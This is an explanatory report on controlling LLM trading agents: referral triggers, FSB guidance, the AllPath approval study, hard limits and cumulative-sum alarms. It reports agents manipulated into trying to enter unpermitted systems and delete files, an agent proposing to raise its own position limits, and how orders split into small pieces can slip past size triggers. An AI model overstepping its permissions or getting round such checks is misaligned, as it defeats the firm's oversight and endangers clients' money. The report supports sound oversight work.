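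The difficulty is noticing a material change. ESMA warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose the agent raises its average order size by 3% every night, and the firm reviews any change above 10%. No single change would trigger a review, but after 20 nights the average order would have grown from $5,000 to about $9,000. If the firm compared each version with the last one it had tested, instead of the previous night's, the fourth change would trigger a review.

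An agent with a memory can change its behavior without any change to its code. After a losing trade, it might write itself a note to buy earlier next time, and then behave differently for weeks. A literal reading of ESMA's definition is unworkable because it would make every such note a material change that needs approval. But counting only changes to code or to the model would defeat the purpose of the rule, since none of the notes would then need approval.

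A firm could avoid the choice by testing what the agent does. Each night, software would give the agent the same 100 stored market situations, several times each because its answers vary, and compare its orders with those of the version the firm last approved. If the approved version bought in 30 situations and the new one bought in 55, the agent would stay switched off until a person had reviewed it. The test would also catch it if the language model's supplier changed the model without announcing it.

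The test situations would have to be invented or very recent, because a model may recognize older ones. Wang and Saxena gave Gemini a false report that hackers had posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013, which said that explosions had injured Barack Obama. Gemini sold in 28% of cases, and most of its other replies identified the hack or called the report a hoax. When the researchers replaced Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96% of cases.

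## Deciding which actions the agent must refer to a person

An order can pass every automatic limit and still need a person's review, so a firm has to decide which of the agent's actions must wait for approval. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published its final guidance on AI in financial institutions on 15 October 2026. The guidance calls for clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

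### What the Financial Stability Board wants

The tenth of the guidance's 12 "sound practices" covers human oversight. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the practices are voluntary and firms can adapt them to their size and risks. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a note on the June draft, the law firm Skadden still expects them to influence supervisors. A regulated firm may therefore have to explain to its supervisor why it has no triggers.

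The FSB's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) suggested listing the actions an agent may never take and those that need approval, such as high-risk steps or steps outside the scope people originally gave it. For agents that carry out financial transactions, it suggested requiring approval by one person, or authorisation by two, above a certain value, which it didn't specify.

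According to the draft, having a person approve every decision is suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, such as in health insurance claims. For highly autonomous agents, the draft described "human-in-command" oversight, in which people decide how much autonomy an agent has and set its guardrails. Referral triggers are one of those guardrails.

In the final version, the FSB asks for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". Reuters reports that it instead warns that an agent's reasoning differs from a person's and that an agent may pursue a goal in unexpected ways. The new wording is more useful to anyone writing triggers. A junior trader asked to protect an account against inflation would probably check with someone before putting 90% of it into oil companies, even if no rule required it. A firm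 can't rely on an agent to do that, so it has to write down conditions that it could leave unstated for a person.

The industry mainly objected to prescriptive rules. GFMA (2026), a trade body for large banks and securities firms, generally supported the draft but wanted it to stay principles-based, and didn't want the practices or their case studies treated as detailed requirements. That is a reasonable objection to a single dollar threshold for every bank, but it doesn't help a firm that hasn't chosen its own. Some regulators also question human approval. In May, Bank of England and FSB executives suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). A firm that accepts this view still has to decide which actions, if any, a person should approve.

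### Working out when a referral is worth it

A short calculation gives "risk-based" a fairly exact meaning. It needs four quantities:

- p, the chance that the action is an error
- L, the loss if it is
- q, the share of errors that the reviewer catches
- c, the cost of the review, including the delay

Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the account still loses p × (1 − q) × L on average through the errors the reviewer misses, and it pays c every time. The review is worth it when the loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

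p × q × L > c

The agent should therefore refer an action when p is above c ÷ (q × L).

In the invented account, the agent plans to buy $800,000 of one company's shares. If the plan is a mistake and the account has to sell the shares at prices 0.5% lower, L is $4,000. Two minutes of a reviewer's time costs about $2 on a salary of $100,000, and the delay costs another $8, so c is $10. With a perfect reviewer, the agent should refer the plan if the chance of an error is above 0.25%. If the reviewer catches only half of all errors, the threshold rises to 0.5%.

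The formula sends fewer plans to a worse reviewer, but it only compares a review with no review. If q is low, the firm should also look for ways to raise it, or block such plans automatically.

For an ordinary $5,000 order, the same 0.5% loss comes to $25. A $10 review would be worth it only if the order had at least a 40% chance of being wrong, or 80% with the reviewer who catches half of the errors. This is a better argument against having a person approve every order than the shortage of reviewers, because it would hold even if the firm could hire all eleven.

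The cost of delay is easy to underestimate. In the example, it is $8, or a thousandth of a percent of the $800,000. If it were a hundredth of a percent, c would be $82 and the threshold with a perfect reviewer would be about 2%. A purchase that the agent plans to spread over a week can wait two minutes, but a response to breaking news may lose most of its value in that time.

The formula is too simple in three ways. Reviewers sometimes refuse good trades, so c should include the profit lost when they do. A supervisor has time for only about 195 two-minute reviews in a session. If more actions than that qualify, the firm should refer the ones where a minute of review prevents the largest expected loss. The formula also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $4 million as equal to a certain loss of $4,000, though the first is worse for the owner of a $10 million account. For losses that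 large, the firm should require a referral or forbid the action, however small p seems.

### Triggers that software can check

Nobody knows p for an individual order. What software can check is whether there is some sign that p or L is unusually high.

| Trigger | Why it matters | Example in the invented account | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A mistake costs more | A plan to buy over $200,000 of one company's shares in a day | The plan lapses |
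| Irreversibility | No later trade can undo the mistake | A transfer of money out of the account | The money stays |
| Novelty | Nobody has tested the agent on this | The agent's first order for an option | The order lapses |
| Conflicting data | At least one source is wrong | Two price feeds that differ by more than 0.5% | The agent leaves that share alone |
| Change to its own rules | The mistake repeats in every later order | A new version of the strategy | The old version keeps trading |
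| Change to its own permissions | Other controls may stop working | A request for a higher limit | The limit stays |

Size is the easiest criterion to measure but also the easiest to get round. A trigger on single orders above $50,000 would miss the $800,000 plan if the agent split it into 160 ordinary orders, so the software has to track their combined value. The firm can also check whether its threshold is too low by comparing the cost of reviews with the losses they prevent. Reversing a $50,000 order at prices 0.5% lower costs $250, so a $10 review is worth it if more than 4% of such orders are wrong and the reviewer catches every error. If the supervisor found only one mistake in the first 200 reviews, the firm should probably raise the threshold.

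Whether an action can be undone can matter more than its size. The firm can sell shares the agent bought by mistake, usually at a small loss, but may never recover bitcoin sent to the wrong address. So sending $4,000 of bitcoin there can cost as much as wrongly buying $800,000 of shares in the example. The FSB draft suggested restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment. A trading agent rarely has a good reason to move money out of its account, so the firm would lose little by having a person make every such transfer.

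A novelty rule should cover the agent's first order for each new type of instrument or market, and its first use of a new data source. If the rule also covered every company the agent hadn't traded before, an agent with 500 companies to choose from might refer hundreds of orders in its first week, nearly all of them routine. Anything the firm has a record of testing does not count as new.

Software outside the model has to check for conflicting data. It could compare two price feeds, or the holdings in the agent's prompt with the broker's records. A missing value should count as a conflict, since Citigroup's system filled one in with −1, which hid the size of the basket. News is harder to compare, but a firm could require a referral whenever the agent proposes to sell most of a position because of a single unsourced report. That rule would have covered the false headlines that Wang and Saxena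 gave their models.

### When the agent changes its own rules

It is more important to refer a change of strategy than almost any single order, because every later order will repeat any mistake in the strategy. If a new version made each order in the invented account cost 0.05% more than it should, the loss would be only $2.50 an order, but $5,000 a day and $25,000 after five sessions. Half an hour of a reviewer's time costs about $31, so a review would be worth paying for even if the reviewer caught only half of all bad revisions and only one revision in 400 was bad.

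Delay also does less harm here. If the agent proposes the revision after the market closes, a person has until the next morning to read it, and the agent misses no trades.

Lowering a position limit is usually safer than raising it, so a firm short of reviewers could let the agent tighten its own rules and refer only the changes that loosen them. The firm would have to check the effect of each change, since moving a stop-loss closer to the market looks like tightening but may make the agent sell in an ordinary dip.

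An agent seldom needs a tool for widening its own permissions, so a firm can leave that tool out. DIGIT describes a case in the FSB's report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. An approval request from an agent manipulated in this way would be evidence of an attack, and the firm should investigate it before considering whether to grant it.

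### Why the model's own confidence is a weak trigger

The FSB draft gives a low confidence score as an example of when a person should intervene. This trigger is attractive because the model can attach a score to every order with very little extra computation. But in Alpha Arena the scores had no visible connection with results, and there are good reasons to expect problems elsewhere.

A score may measure the wrong thing. A trader who is right 55% of the time can be very good, so a score of 0.55 for the chance of a profit doesn't mean the order has a 45% chance of being a mistake. The formula needs the chance that the agent has misread something, broken an instruction or misunderstood its task.

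The score also depends on the same prompt as the order, so a misreading of the prompt can distort both. A model that reads a list of falling prices in reverse may interpret them as a clear upward trend and return a high score for an order that a person should stop.

With a threshold of 0.25%, the firm would also need scores that reliably separate orders with a 0.1% chance of error from those with a 0.5% chance. To check this, someone would have to review about 4,000 orders from each group, expecting four errors in the first and 20 in the second. At two minutes an order, each group would take 133 hours. The firm would have to repeat the review whenever it changed models, because models use the scale differently. A cut-off that sent half of GPT-5's orders to a person might send none of Qwen's.

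Running the same prompt five times and referring the order to a person if the answers disagree is somewhat better than relying on the model's description of itself. Disagreement shows that the decision is unstable. This check wouldn't catch a mistake the model makes every time, and it costs five times as much to run.

A firm can still record confidence scores and check whether low ones predict mistakes. Until it has that evidence, a low score could be a reason to refer an order, but a high score shouldn't exempt an order from the other triggers.

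### Too many alarms

Even an accurate trigger produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. If two of a day's 2,000 orders are bad, a trigger that flags 95% of bad orders and 2% of good ones would flag, on average, 1.9 bad orders and about 40 good ones, so only one alarm in 22 would be real. With one bad order a day, about one alarm in 43 would be real.

Whether 40 false alarms in 42 reviews is acceptable depends on how much the errors cost. The reviews would take 84 minutes and cost $420 at $10 each. If each bad order would lose $25, even a perfect reviewer would save less than $50. If each instead started a run that would lose $4,000, a reviewer who caught half of the flagged errors would save $3,800 a day, far more than the reviews cost.

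But q probably won't stay at a half, because after 21 false alarms a supervisor has good reason to expect the next one to be false as well. At $4,000 an error, the reviews pay for themselves until q falls below about 6%. However, they also take the supervisor more than a fifth of the session, and nobody watches the rest of the account during that time.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more bad orders. If the firm could cut wrong flags from 2% of good orders to 0.2%, it would get four false alarms a day, and about one alarm in three would be real. That change might be worthwhile even if the flag then caught only 70% of bad orders. Grouping related alerts also helps. Citigroup's software produced 284 alerts for a single mistake, when one message about the whole basket would have been more informative. In the invented account, 160 orders that belong to one plan should produce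 one referral.

When errors are rare, it is also hard to tell whether the supervisor is paying attention. The FSB draft sensibly suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve whatever an agent recommends. But if only one in 22 alarms is a real error, a perfect reviewer would approve about 95% of the flagged actions, and so might someone who hardly read them. Telling the two apart would require planting errors among the actions they review.

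### When nobody answers

The supervisor will sometimes be at lunch or busy with another referral, so each referral needs a deadline and a default outcome if nobody answers in time. For an order that adds to the account's positions, the sensible default is to let it lapse. If the order instead went through after ten minutes without an answer, it would have been delayed and still not reviewed.

A late answer can also be a problem. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent whose operator had to approve some of its orders. According to the agent's notes, the delay was about 20 to 120 minutes for volatile shares. In one case the agent meant to sell shares in the chipmaker Micron above $1,050, but the order filled at $1,038. In another, it meant to buy below $1,030 but paid $1,034. An approval should therefore apply only within a stated price range. AllPath's approval screen shows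 the price when the rule triggered, the current price and the difference. In a demonstration, the screen shows a purchase meant for a price below $155 when the share price is $164.15. Software could reject that order without asking anyone.

It is harder to decide when the agent must ask before reducing a position. AllPath's limits on order value never block an order that closes an option position, because a control that traps someone in a losing position is itself dangerous. But selling can also be a mistake, as with the false headlines. A reasonable compromise would be to let a sale go ahead without a person's reply if it follows an exit price that a person approved beforehand, but to hold it for a reply if the agent has just come up with it because of a news story.

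Old requests need to expire. AllPath's approval links work once and stop working after 24 hours, and a newer proposal from its chat agent cancels an older one for the same strategy. Before an approved change takes effect, software also checks that nobody has altered the strategy since the agent proposed the change. While Zhang was building the system, a reviewer found that without this check, approving an old proposal could have undone a stop-loss that someone had tightened in the meantime.

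If three referrals in a row lapse, the firm should assume nobody is on duty. It could then bar the agent from opening new positions until a person responds.

### AllPath with and without approval

AllPath is also the best available evidence on what happens when a firm stops requiring approval for an agent's changes to its own strategy. It has run since August 2026 on a paper account, which holds pretend money but trades at live market prices. A second account copied the operator's real holdings but never sent an order.

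Each strategy is a text file with a reason for holding the shares and a set of rules, such as "sell everything below $170". Ordinary code compares the rules with market prices every 15 to 60 minutes. After the close, a language model, Claude Opus 5, reviews the day and may propose changes to the rules. It can't change whether a strategy's orders need approval or whether the strategy is switched on. Code checks that each proposal obeys these restrictions and looks for mix-ups between versions.

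For the first two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve every proposal. For the next five weeks, changes from the nightly review took effect automatically if they passed the code's checks. The operator still had to approve changes proposed by the chat agent, which the operator could talk to at any time.

| Source of proposals | Who decided | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly review, 11–27 August | Operator | 6 | 4 approved, 2 vetoed |
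| Nightly review, 27 August–2 October | Code alone | 56 | All took effect |
| Chat agent, 28 August–2 October | Operator | 57 | 53 approved, 1 vetoed, 3 replaced by newer ones |

Of the 119 proposals, the operator vetoed three and the code rejected none. Both August vetoes came after chip shares had risen, leaving the agent's planned purchases too far below the market price to fill. The agent proposed buying closer to the current price, but the operator thought the rise was part of a cycle and preferred to wait. Code could not have settled that disagreement. The vetoes show that a person can add a different opinion, but Zhang doesn't report the account's returns, so it isn't clear that the agent was wrong or that the operator's opinion was useful.

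One of those proposals would also have raised the limits on how much of the account one position could take up. The code allowed this because those limits were among the strategy's ordinary rules. A firm that bars an agent from changing its own permissions should check where each limit is stored.

The agent could also use the approval process to correct a person's mistake. The nightly review found that a strategy for Nvidia shares measured positions as a fraction of the account, such as 0.2, but capped them at 12. The person who set the limit had meant 12%. No position could reach 12 times the account, so the limit had no effect. In the review's first proposal, the agent asked to correct the limit, and the operator approved.

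The operator's six August decisions took a median of 8.8 hours. The fastest took 11 minutes and the slowest, over a weekend, took 80.7 hours. Such delays would be far too long for decisions about orders but are mostly acceptable for decisions about strategies. US markets are closed for 17.5 hours between regular sessions, so an answer that took the median time would arrive before the next open if the agent asked at the close.

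Once the approval step was gone, the agent added 19 rules by itself, and the operator later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. This is the study's most useful result, but the number needs some care. Four of the 11 were the same exit rule, which the agent had added to four strategies on one night and the operator removed from all four on one day. Zhang also points out that an operator may remove a rule for reasons other than its being wrong.

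Still, a night's wait for approval would have been much shorter than eight days under a rule the operator didn't want to keep. In the invented account, eight days would include five or six trading sessions and at least 10,000 orders. A firm could get most of the benefit by referring only new rules to a person. Of the 56 automatic revisions, 16 added rules, about three such revisions a week.

AllPath's evidence on referring orders is much thinner. Only 12 share orders went through the approval queue, and the operator approved 11. The operator also co-wrote the paper, ran the two arrangements one after the other in different market conditions, and had no money at stake in the paper-trading account. Zhang accepts that real losses might make a person more vigilant or more inclined to override the agent out of anxiety. The approval rate for chat proposals is weak evidence of how well a reviewer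 catches mistakes, because the operator used the chat to request changes, including the removal of those 11 rules.

### Problems that never reach the queue

The most worrying failures at AllPath produced no referral. All four of its live strategies were once marked as drafts for days. The code monitored only active strategies, so the stop-losses on these four were not working, but every page displayed them as normal. The operator eventually noticed. AllPath now labels such strategies "not monitored" wherever they appear.

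In another case, the broker's system returned a success message without an order number, and AllPath recorded the order as submitted. This happened with five rules that could each trigger only once, so all five were used up on trades that never happened. The operator found the problem by reading the journal, and the software now treats a missing order number as an error.

A referral trigger responds to something the agent tries to do, so it can't catch a strategy that has silently stopped. To catch that, a firm needs to check that expected actions have happened. In the invented account, software outside the agent could compare positions with working stop-losses every five minutes and call the supervisor if a position had no stop-loss. It could also call if the agent had sent no orders for ten minutes, when it would normally have sent about 51.

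## Setting the measurements and limits that halt the agent

Software can easily detect a position without a stop-loss or an agent that has stopped sending orders, because the firm knows exactly what to expect. Most faults are less obvious, so to halt an agent in time, a firm has to choose which quantities to measure and set a limit for each that halts trading.

### What to measure

Seven measurements cover most of the ways the agent in the invented account could go wrong. The limits below are examples, and a firm would have to adjust them to fit its own agent's records.

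| Measurement | Example of a limit | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | The account is down $250,000 since the open | A large loss from any cause |
| Exposure | Purchases of one company's shares exceed sales by $200,000 in a day | A long run of normal-sized orders in one direction |
| Order rate | 20 orders in a minute | A loop |
| Execution cost | Trades cost 0.05% more than usual | A strategy that chases prices |
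| Departure from the mandate | One industry exceeds 25% of the account, or the agent orders something outside an approved list | The switch into oil companies |
| Stale data | The newest price is more than ten seconds old | A frozen price feed |
| Loss of contact | The supervisor hasn't checked in for 30 minutes | An empty desk |

The loss limit has to be loose because an agent working properly would be down more than $50,000 at some moment on about six days in ten. A $250,000 limit would stop it on about three days a year, or somewhat more often in a real market, where large moves are more common than the normal distribution implies. But a fault could then lose $250,000 before the limit stopped the agent, so the other measurements have to catch most faults earlier.

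The order rate can give a much faster warning. The agent sends about five orders a minute. If they arrived at random, it would send 20 or more in a minute about once in 20 years. Real agents send orders in bursts, for instance when they split up a large plan, so the firm should look at the agent's busiest minutes over several weeks before it chooses a limit.

Execution cost is the difference between the price when the agent decided to trade and the price it got, plus fees. It can reveal a fault even when every order looks normal. It also rises when the market becomes harder to trade in, so a high cost doesn't prove that the agent is faulty.

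A share with a daily volatility of 2% typically moves about 0.1% in a minute and 0.3% in ten minutes, so a price soon becomes inaccurate. The software should check the time on the latest price and also check that prices are changing across many shares at once, because a broken feed can send the same price again with a new time.

The model can also introduce a wrong figure itself. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) checks for this by requiring every figure an agent asserts to trace back to a result that one of its tools returned. In the invented account, software could reject an order if the agent's justification mentioned a price it had never received. The check wouldn't catch a model that read real prices in the wrong sequence.

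To detect loss of contact, the monitoring software could ask the supervisor every half hour to confirm that someone is at the desk. People soon learn to press a button without looking, so the software might ask them to name the account's largest holding instead. If nobody answered, the agent could be limited to closing positions. The monitoring software needs a similar rule for when it can't reach the broker, because the agent is then effectively unsupervised.

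Where the measurements come from matters as much as which ones are chosen. Wang and Saxena recommend calculating stop-losses from the broker's or exchange's data rather than data the language model has interpreted. Otherwise, someone who planted a false price could both mislead the agent and disable its stop-loss.

### Hard limits and statistical alarms

A hard limit is a value that the account must not pass. Software can enforce one from the first day because it requires no record of how the agent usually behaves. A statistical alarm goes off when the agent's behaviour differs from normal, so it does need that record, and it will sometimes go off when nothing is wrong.

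The firm should use hard limits for losses, exposure, the mandate, stale data and contact, because crossing one, such as the $200,000 limit on one company, is a problem in itself. It should use statistical alarms for gradual changes in execution cost, because a rise of 0.05% is only a sign that there may be a problem. The order rate needs both, because a malfunctioning agent can speed up suddenly or drift a little further from its usual pattern every hour.

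*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a useful set of hard limits for agents in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Ordinary code checks every order against them before it goes out:

- a cap on the money in each trade
- a cap on the total in all open positions
- a cap on related contracts that depend on the same event
- a stop-loss that closes any position after it loses a fixed fraction of its cost
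- a drawdown limit that prevents the agent from opening new positions

The code also rejects orders based on stale data and orders for contracts outside an approved list. Because the checks run outside the prompt, the firm gets a definite reason for each rejection and can audit it later. A share account has no exact equivalent of the cap on related contracts, but a limit on each industry serves much the same purpose, since holdings in ten oil companies can each stay within their own limits and still all lose value at once.

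Wang and Saxena also recommend adjusting stop-losses and position sizes to volatility. A $100,000 position with a stop-loss 3% away puts $3,000 at risk. If volatility doubles, the same stop-loss will trigger on ordinary movements much more often. Halving the position to $50,000 and doubling the stop-loss distance to 6% allows for larger movements and keeps the risk at $3,000, provided the position closes at the stop price.

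### How much time the firm has

Suppose the agent gets stuck in a loop and sends 80 orders a minute, 50 of them to buy a company's shares and 30 to sell. If each $5,000 order loses 0.5%, the account loses $2,000 a minute. The firm is prepared to lose $50,000 to a fault, and expects to spend $10,000 of that on selling the shares the loop leaves behind. The time it has is:

T = (B − U) ÷ r

The time available to halt the agent is T = (B − U) / r, where B is the loss budget, U is the cost of unwinding the positions and r is the loss rate. If B − U is $40,000 and the loss rate is $2,000 a minute, T is 20 minutes. The whole reaction has to fit into that time, including the delay before anyone notices the problem. If a supervisor took an hour to respond, the loss would reach $120,000 before any of the unwanted shares were sold.

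The cost of unwinding also grows with the delay. The loop buys $100,000 more than it sells each minute, so after 20 minutes the account has $2 million of unwanted shares, and selling them at prices 0.5% lower costs $10,000. After an hour, if no other limit had stopped the agent, the position would be $6 million and would cost $30,000 to unwind. The fault would then cost $150,000 in total, three times the budget.

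B covers only the loss that the fault causes. The loop loses $10,000 in five minutes, but the account's value typically moves by about $11,000 in that time anyway, so a supervisor watching the total might see nothing unusual. The loop sends orders at 16 times the normal rate, so it would reach the limit of 20 orders within 15 seconds, after losing about $500.

A firm can work out T for each fault it can imagine and compare it with how quickly a person would respond. With the same budget and the same $10,000 for unwinding:

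| Fault | Loss rate | Time allowed | Who or what can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loop of 80 orders a minute, each losing 0.5% | $2,000 a minute | 20 minutes | Software |
| The normal number of orders, each losing 0.5% | $128 a minute | About 5 hours | A supervisor on duty |
| A new version of the strategy that costs 0.05% more per order | $5,000 a day | 8 sessions | A daily review |

Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute. At that rate, $40,000 would have been lost in a quarter of a second, so only a check on the orders before they were sent could have helped.

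A halt must be automatic whenever T is shorter than the longest time a person might realistically take. Twenty minutes may be too short even for a supervisor whose median time to catch a fault is 12 minutes, because half of the catches take longer than that, and in the invented trial the supervisor missed a third of the faults altogether. The limits on order rate, exposure and daily losses therefore have to act without a person. The limits on stale data and lost contact do too, since nobody may be there to ask. An order outside the mandate needs only an automatic block, and a person can then decide whether to stop the agent. A slow rise in execution cost can go to a person first, with a pause if nobody replies.

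The formula works only if stopping the agent stops the loss. If the account holds $2 million of one company's shares and they fall 10% on bad news, the account loses $200,000 whether or not the agent is running. Only a limit on exposure, set beforehand, would reduce that loss.

### Why a drawdown limit says little about the agent

A drawdown limit stops the agent if the account falls by a set amount, such as 5%, from its highest level. It protects the client's money but is a poor way to tell whether the agent is working. Many firms would start with this limit because it is easy to explain to a client.

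If an agent has no edge, meaning that its trades neither make nor lose money on average, its account will still eventually fall 5% below its peak by chance. The average time to reach a drawdown limit of D is D² ÷ s² days, where s is the daily volatility. At 1% volatility, that is 25 days for a 5% limit and 100 days for a 10% limit. Doubling the volatility cuts each wait to a quarter.

Landriault, Li and Zhang (2014), in *On the Frequency of Drawdowns for Brownian Motion Processes*, give a more general formula that allows for an average daily gain or loss, m:

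average wait = (s² × e^(2mD/s²) − s² − 2mD) ÷ 2m²

It treats the account's value as changing continuously and randomly, with constant volatility. For three agents with the same 1% volatility, it gives these waits in trading days.

| Agent | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent: gains about 16% a year | 31 | 159 |
| No edge | 25 | 100 |
| Faulty: loses 0.05% of the account a day | 21 | 74 |

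The faulty agent's strategy costs an extra $5,000 a day. A 5% limit would stop it after 21 days on average, by which time the fault would have cost about $107,000. The same limit would stop the excellent agent after 31 days, so a supervisor who saw the limit trigger would learn very little about which agent was running.

The 10% limit separates the agents better, but the faulty one then runs for 74 days and loses about $370,000. The problem is largely that the account holds shares, so a fall in the whole market can cause a drawdown even when the agent isn't at fault. Comparing the account with a share index removes part of that noise. If the difference between them had a daily volatility of only 0.3%, a 1.5% limit on the account's shortfall against the index would stop the faulty agent after about 15 days and one with no edge after 25, which is still slow.

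The drawdown limit is still useful as a hard cap on the client's losses. Detecting a fault requires a less noisy measurement and a test in which the effects of chance don't accumulate as they do in a drawdown.

### The cumulative-sum test

The statistician Ewan Page published such a test in 1954, and factories have long used it to detect machines that drift out of adjustment. It adds up small deviations until their total is too large to be chance. It first standardises each reading by subtracting the normal average and dividing by the normal standard deviation, so a reading of 0 is average and a reading of 1 is one standard deviation above average.

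Call the standardised reading x and the running total S, which starts at zero. After each reading, the software updates the total:

S becomes max(0, S + x − k)

The agent halts when the running total S exceeds h. Each update subtracts the allowance k, so ordinary readings bring the total back towards zero, but it can't go below zero. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) points out that the same sum describes the wait in a queue. New work lengthens the wait, passing time shortens it, and it can't fall below zero.

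Suppose the average cost of a minute's orders normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.05%. The strategy that costs an extra 0.05% then raises each reading by one standard deviation on average. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, ten minutes might look like this:

| Minute | Reading x | x − 0.5 | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.7 |
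| 5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5.1 |

The agent halts in the tenth minute, although no single reading reached two standard deviations above normal. An alarm that checked each reading separately, with the same rate of false alarms, would trigger only when a reading was more than about 3.07 standard deviations above normal, and would take 52 minutes on average to catch this fault.

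A drawdown limit is a cumulative-sum test with k, the allowance subtracted at each step, set to zero. Each day's loss adds to the drawdown, each gain reduces it, and it can't fall below zero. (*Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016) describes the cumulative-sum alarm as the mirror image of a drawdown.) With no allowance to pull the total back, chance alone carries it over the limit before long.

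### Choosing the allowance and the threshold

The usual choice for k is half the shift that the firm wants to catch, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. The threshold h then sets the balance between false alarms and delay. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund for the average number of readings before an alarm:

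(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) ÷ 2Δ²

Here b is h + 1.166, and Δ is the shift in the readings minus k. When nothing is wrong, the shift is zero and Δ is −0.5. When the readings have risen by one standard deviation, Δ is 0.5.

| | h = 5 | h = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Readings between false alarms | 938 | 19,112 |
| Trading sessions between false alarms, at one reading a minute | 2.4 | 49 |
| False alarms a year | About 106 | About 5 |
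| Minutes to catch a shift of one standard deviation | 10.3 | 16.3 |

Published figures agree closely. A table from the software company SAS gives 931 readings between false alarms at h = 5 and 10.4 readings to catch the shift, but it stops short of h = 8 for this allowance. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (Noonan, 2021) gives thresholds for up to 5,000 readings between false alarms. In that range, an approximation from earlier research, which the same survey reproduces, is within about 1% of the true value. At h = 8, the approximation gives about 19,000 readings between false alarms.

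When the shift exactly cancels the allowance, the test behaves like a drawdown limit, and the SAS table lists an alarm after 38 readings at h = 5. A 5% drawdown limit at 1% volatility would therefore trigger after about 38 days if someone checked it only at the close, or 25 days if software checked it continuously.

For a slow fault, h = 8 is the better choice. The extra 0.05% costs about $13 a minute, so the fault would cost about $130 before an alarm at h = 5 and about $210 at h = 8. Saving $80 isn't worth another hundred false alarms a year. At a loss rate of $2,000 a minute, the six extra minutes would cost $12,000, but a fault that fast should hit a hard limit long before the total reached 5.

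Running more tests also produces more false alarms. At h = 5, a single test has about a one in three chance of a false alarm during a session, and seven independent tests would together produce about three per session. At h = 8, the seven would produce one about every seven sessions. To also detect readings that are too low, such as a drop in the order rate, a firm would need a second running total for each measurement, which would halve the time between false alarms.

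The test detects small shifts more slowly. According to SAS, at h = 5 it takes 142 readings to detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, but only four to detect a shift of two standard deviations. This is why the choice of measurement matters. The account's total value normally varies by about $5,000 in one minute, which almost completely hides an extra $13 in costs. The cost of the minute's trades excludes market movements, so the same $13 stands out.

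The IBM statistician Emmanuel Yashchin and his co-authors used the test on fund managers, whose results depend heavily on chance. The test could detect in 40 months that a manager was no longer beating the benchmark. By their account, people often claim that it takes 40 years to tell whether a fund beats its benchmark. A trading firm can't wait even 40 months, so it has to look at something other than returns.

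### When the readings break the assumptions

The figures for h = 5 and h = 8 assume that each reading is independent of the last, the readings follow a normal distribution, and the firm knows their true average and standard deviation. Noonan reports that if readings are independent and the firm knows their distribution before and after the fault, no other test with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay. Trading data violates all of these assumptions to some degree.

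Busy minutes tend to follow busy minutes, so several high readings in a row may be weaker evidence of a change than they seem. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) found that ignoring this kind of dependence substantially increased false alarms in a version of the test that looks back over a complete set of data. Raising the threshold controlled the false alarms but made the test miss more real changes. Extreme readings also increased false alarms. Trading costs produce many extreme readings, for instance when one order in a rarely traded share moves the price.

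A wrong standard deviation can do as much damage. Suppose the firm measured execution costs during two quiet weeks and set the standard deviation a fifth too low. At h = 5, Siegmund's approximation then puts the average gap between false alarms at 179 readings. That is about two false alarms a session, when the firm expected one every 2.4 sessions.

*Robust Adaptive Control Charts* (2019) warns that frequent false alarms can turn a test into a formality. But it also warns that making a test more robust usually makes it less sensitive, which can be just as annoying.

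A firm can choose h from its own records instead of relying on the normal distribution. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) does this by resampling earlier readings many times to see how high the total goes when nothing is wrong. For the invented account, the firm should resample whole sessions rather than single minutes, so that busy periods stay together. It should also compare each reading with what is normal for that time of day, because trading is usually heaviest near the open and the close. At h = 8, the firm would wait 49 sessions for one false alarm in live trading, so simulation is the only quick way to check the setting.

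A simpler method compares recent readings with the baseline every minute and raises an alarm if the difference is significant at the 5% level, but it is likely to cause false alarms. Each test has a 1 in 20 chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed, and the method runs 390 tests a day. *Who Drifted* (2026) tried a test of this kind on automated systems that score the output of language models. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from the other. Some of the alarms that seemed to detect a real change also came before the change had happened.

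The same paper favours a newer method called an e-process, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level however long it runs. Its false-alarm rate was about 3%, and it detected 83% to 100% of the changes, depending on the dataset and the kind of change. It needed no calibration data, which would suit a firm with a new agent and no history. But these results came from a language model's scores, not trading costs, so a firm should test the method on its own records before relying on it.

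### Tuning the test to a language model

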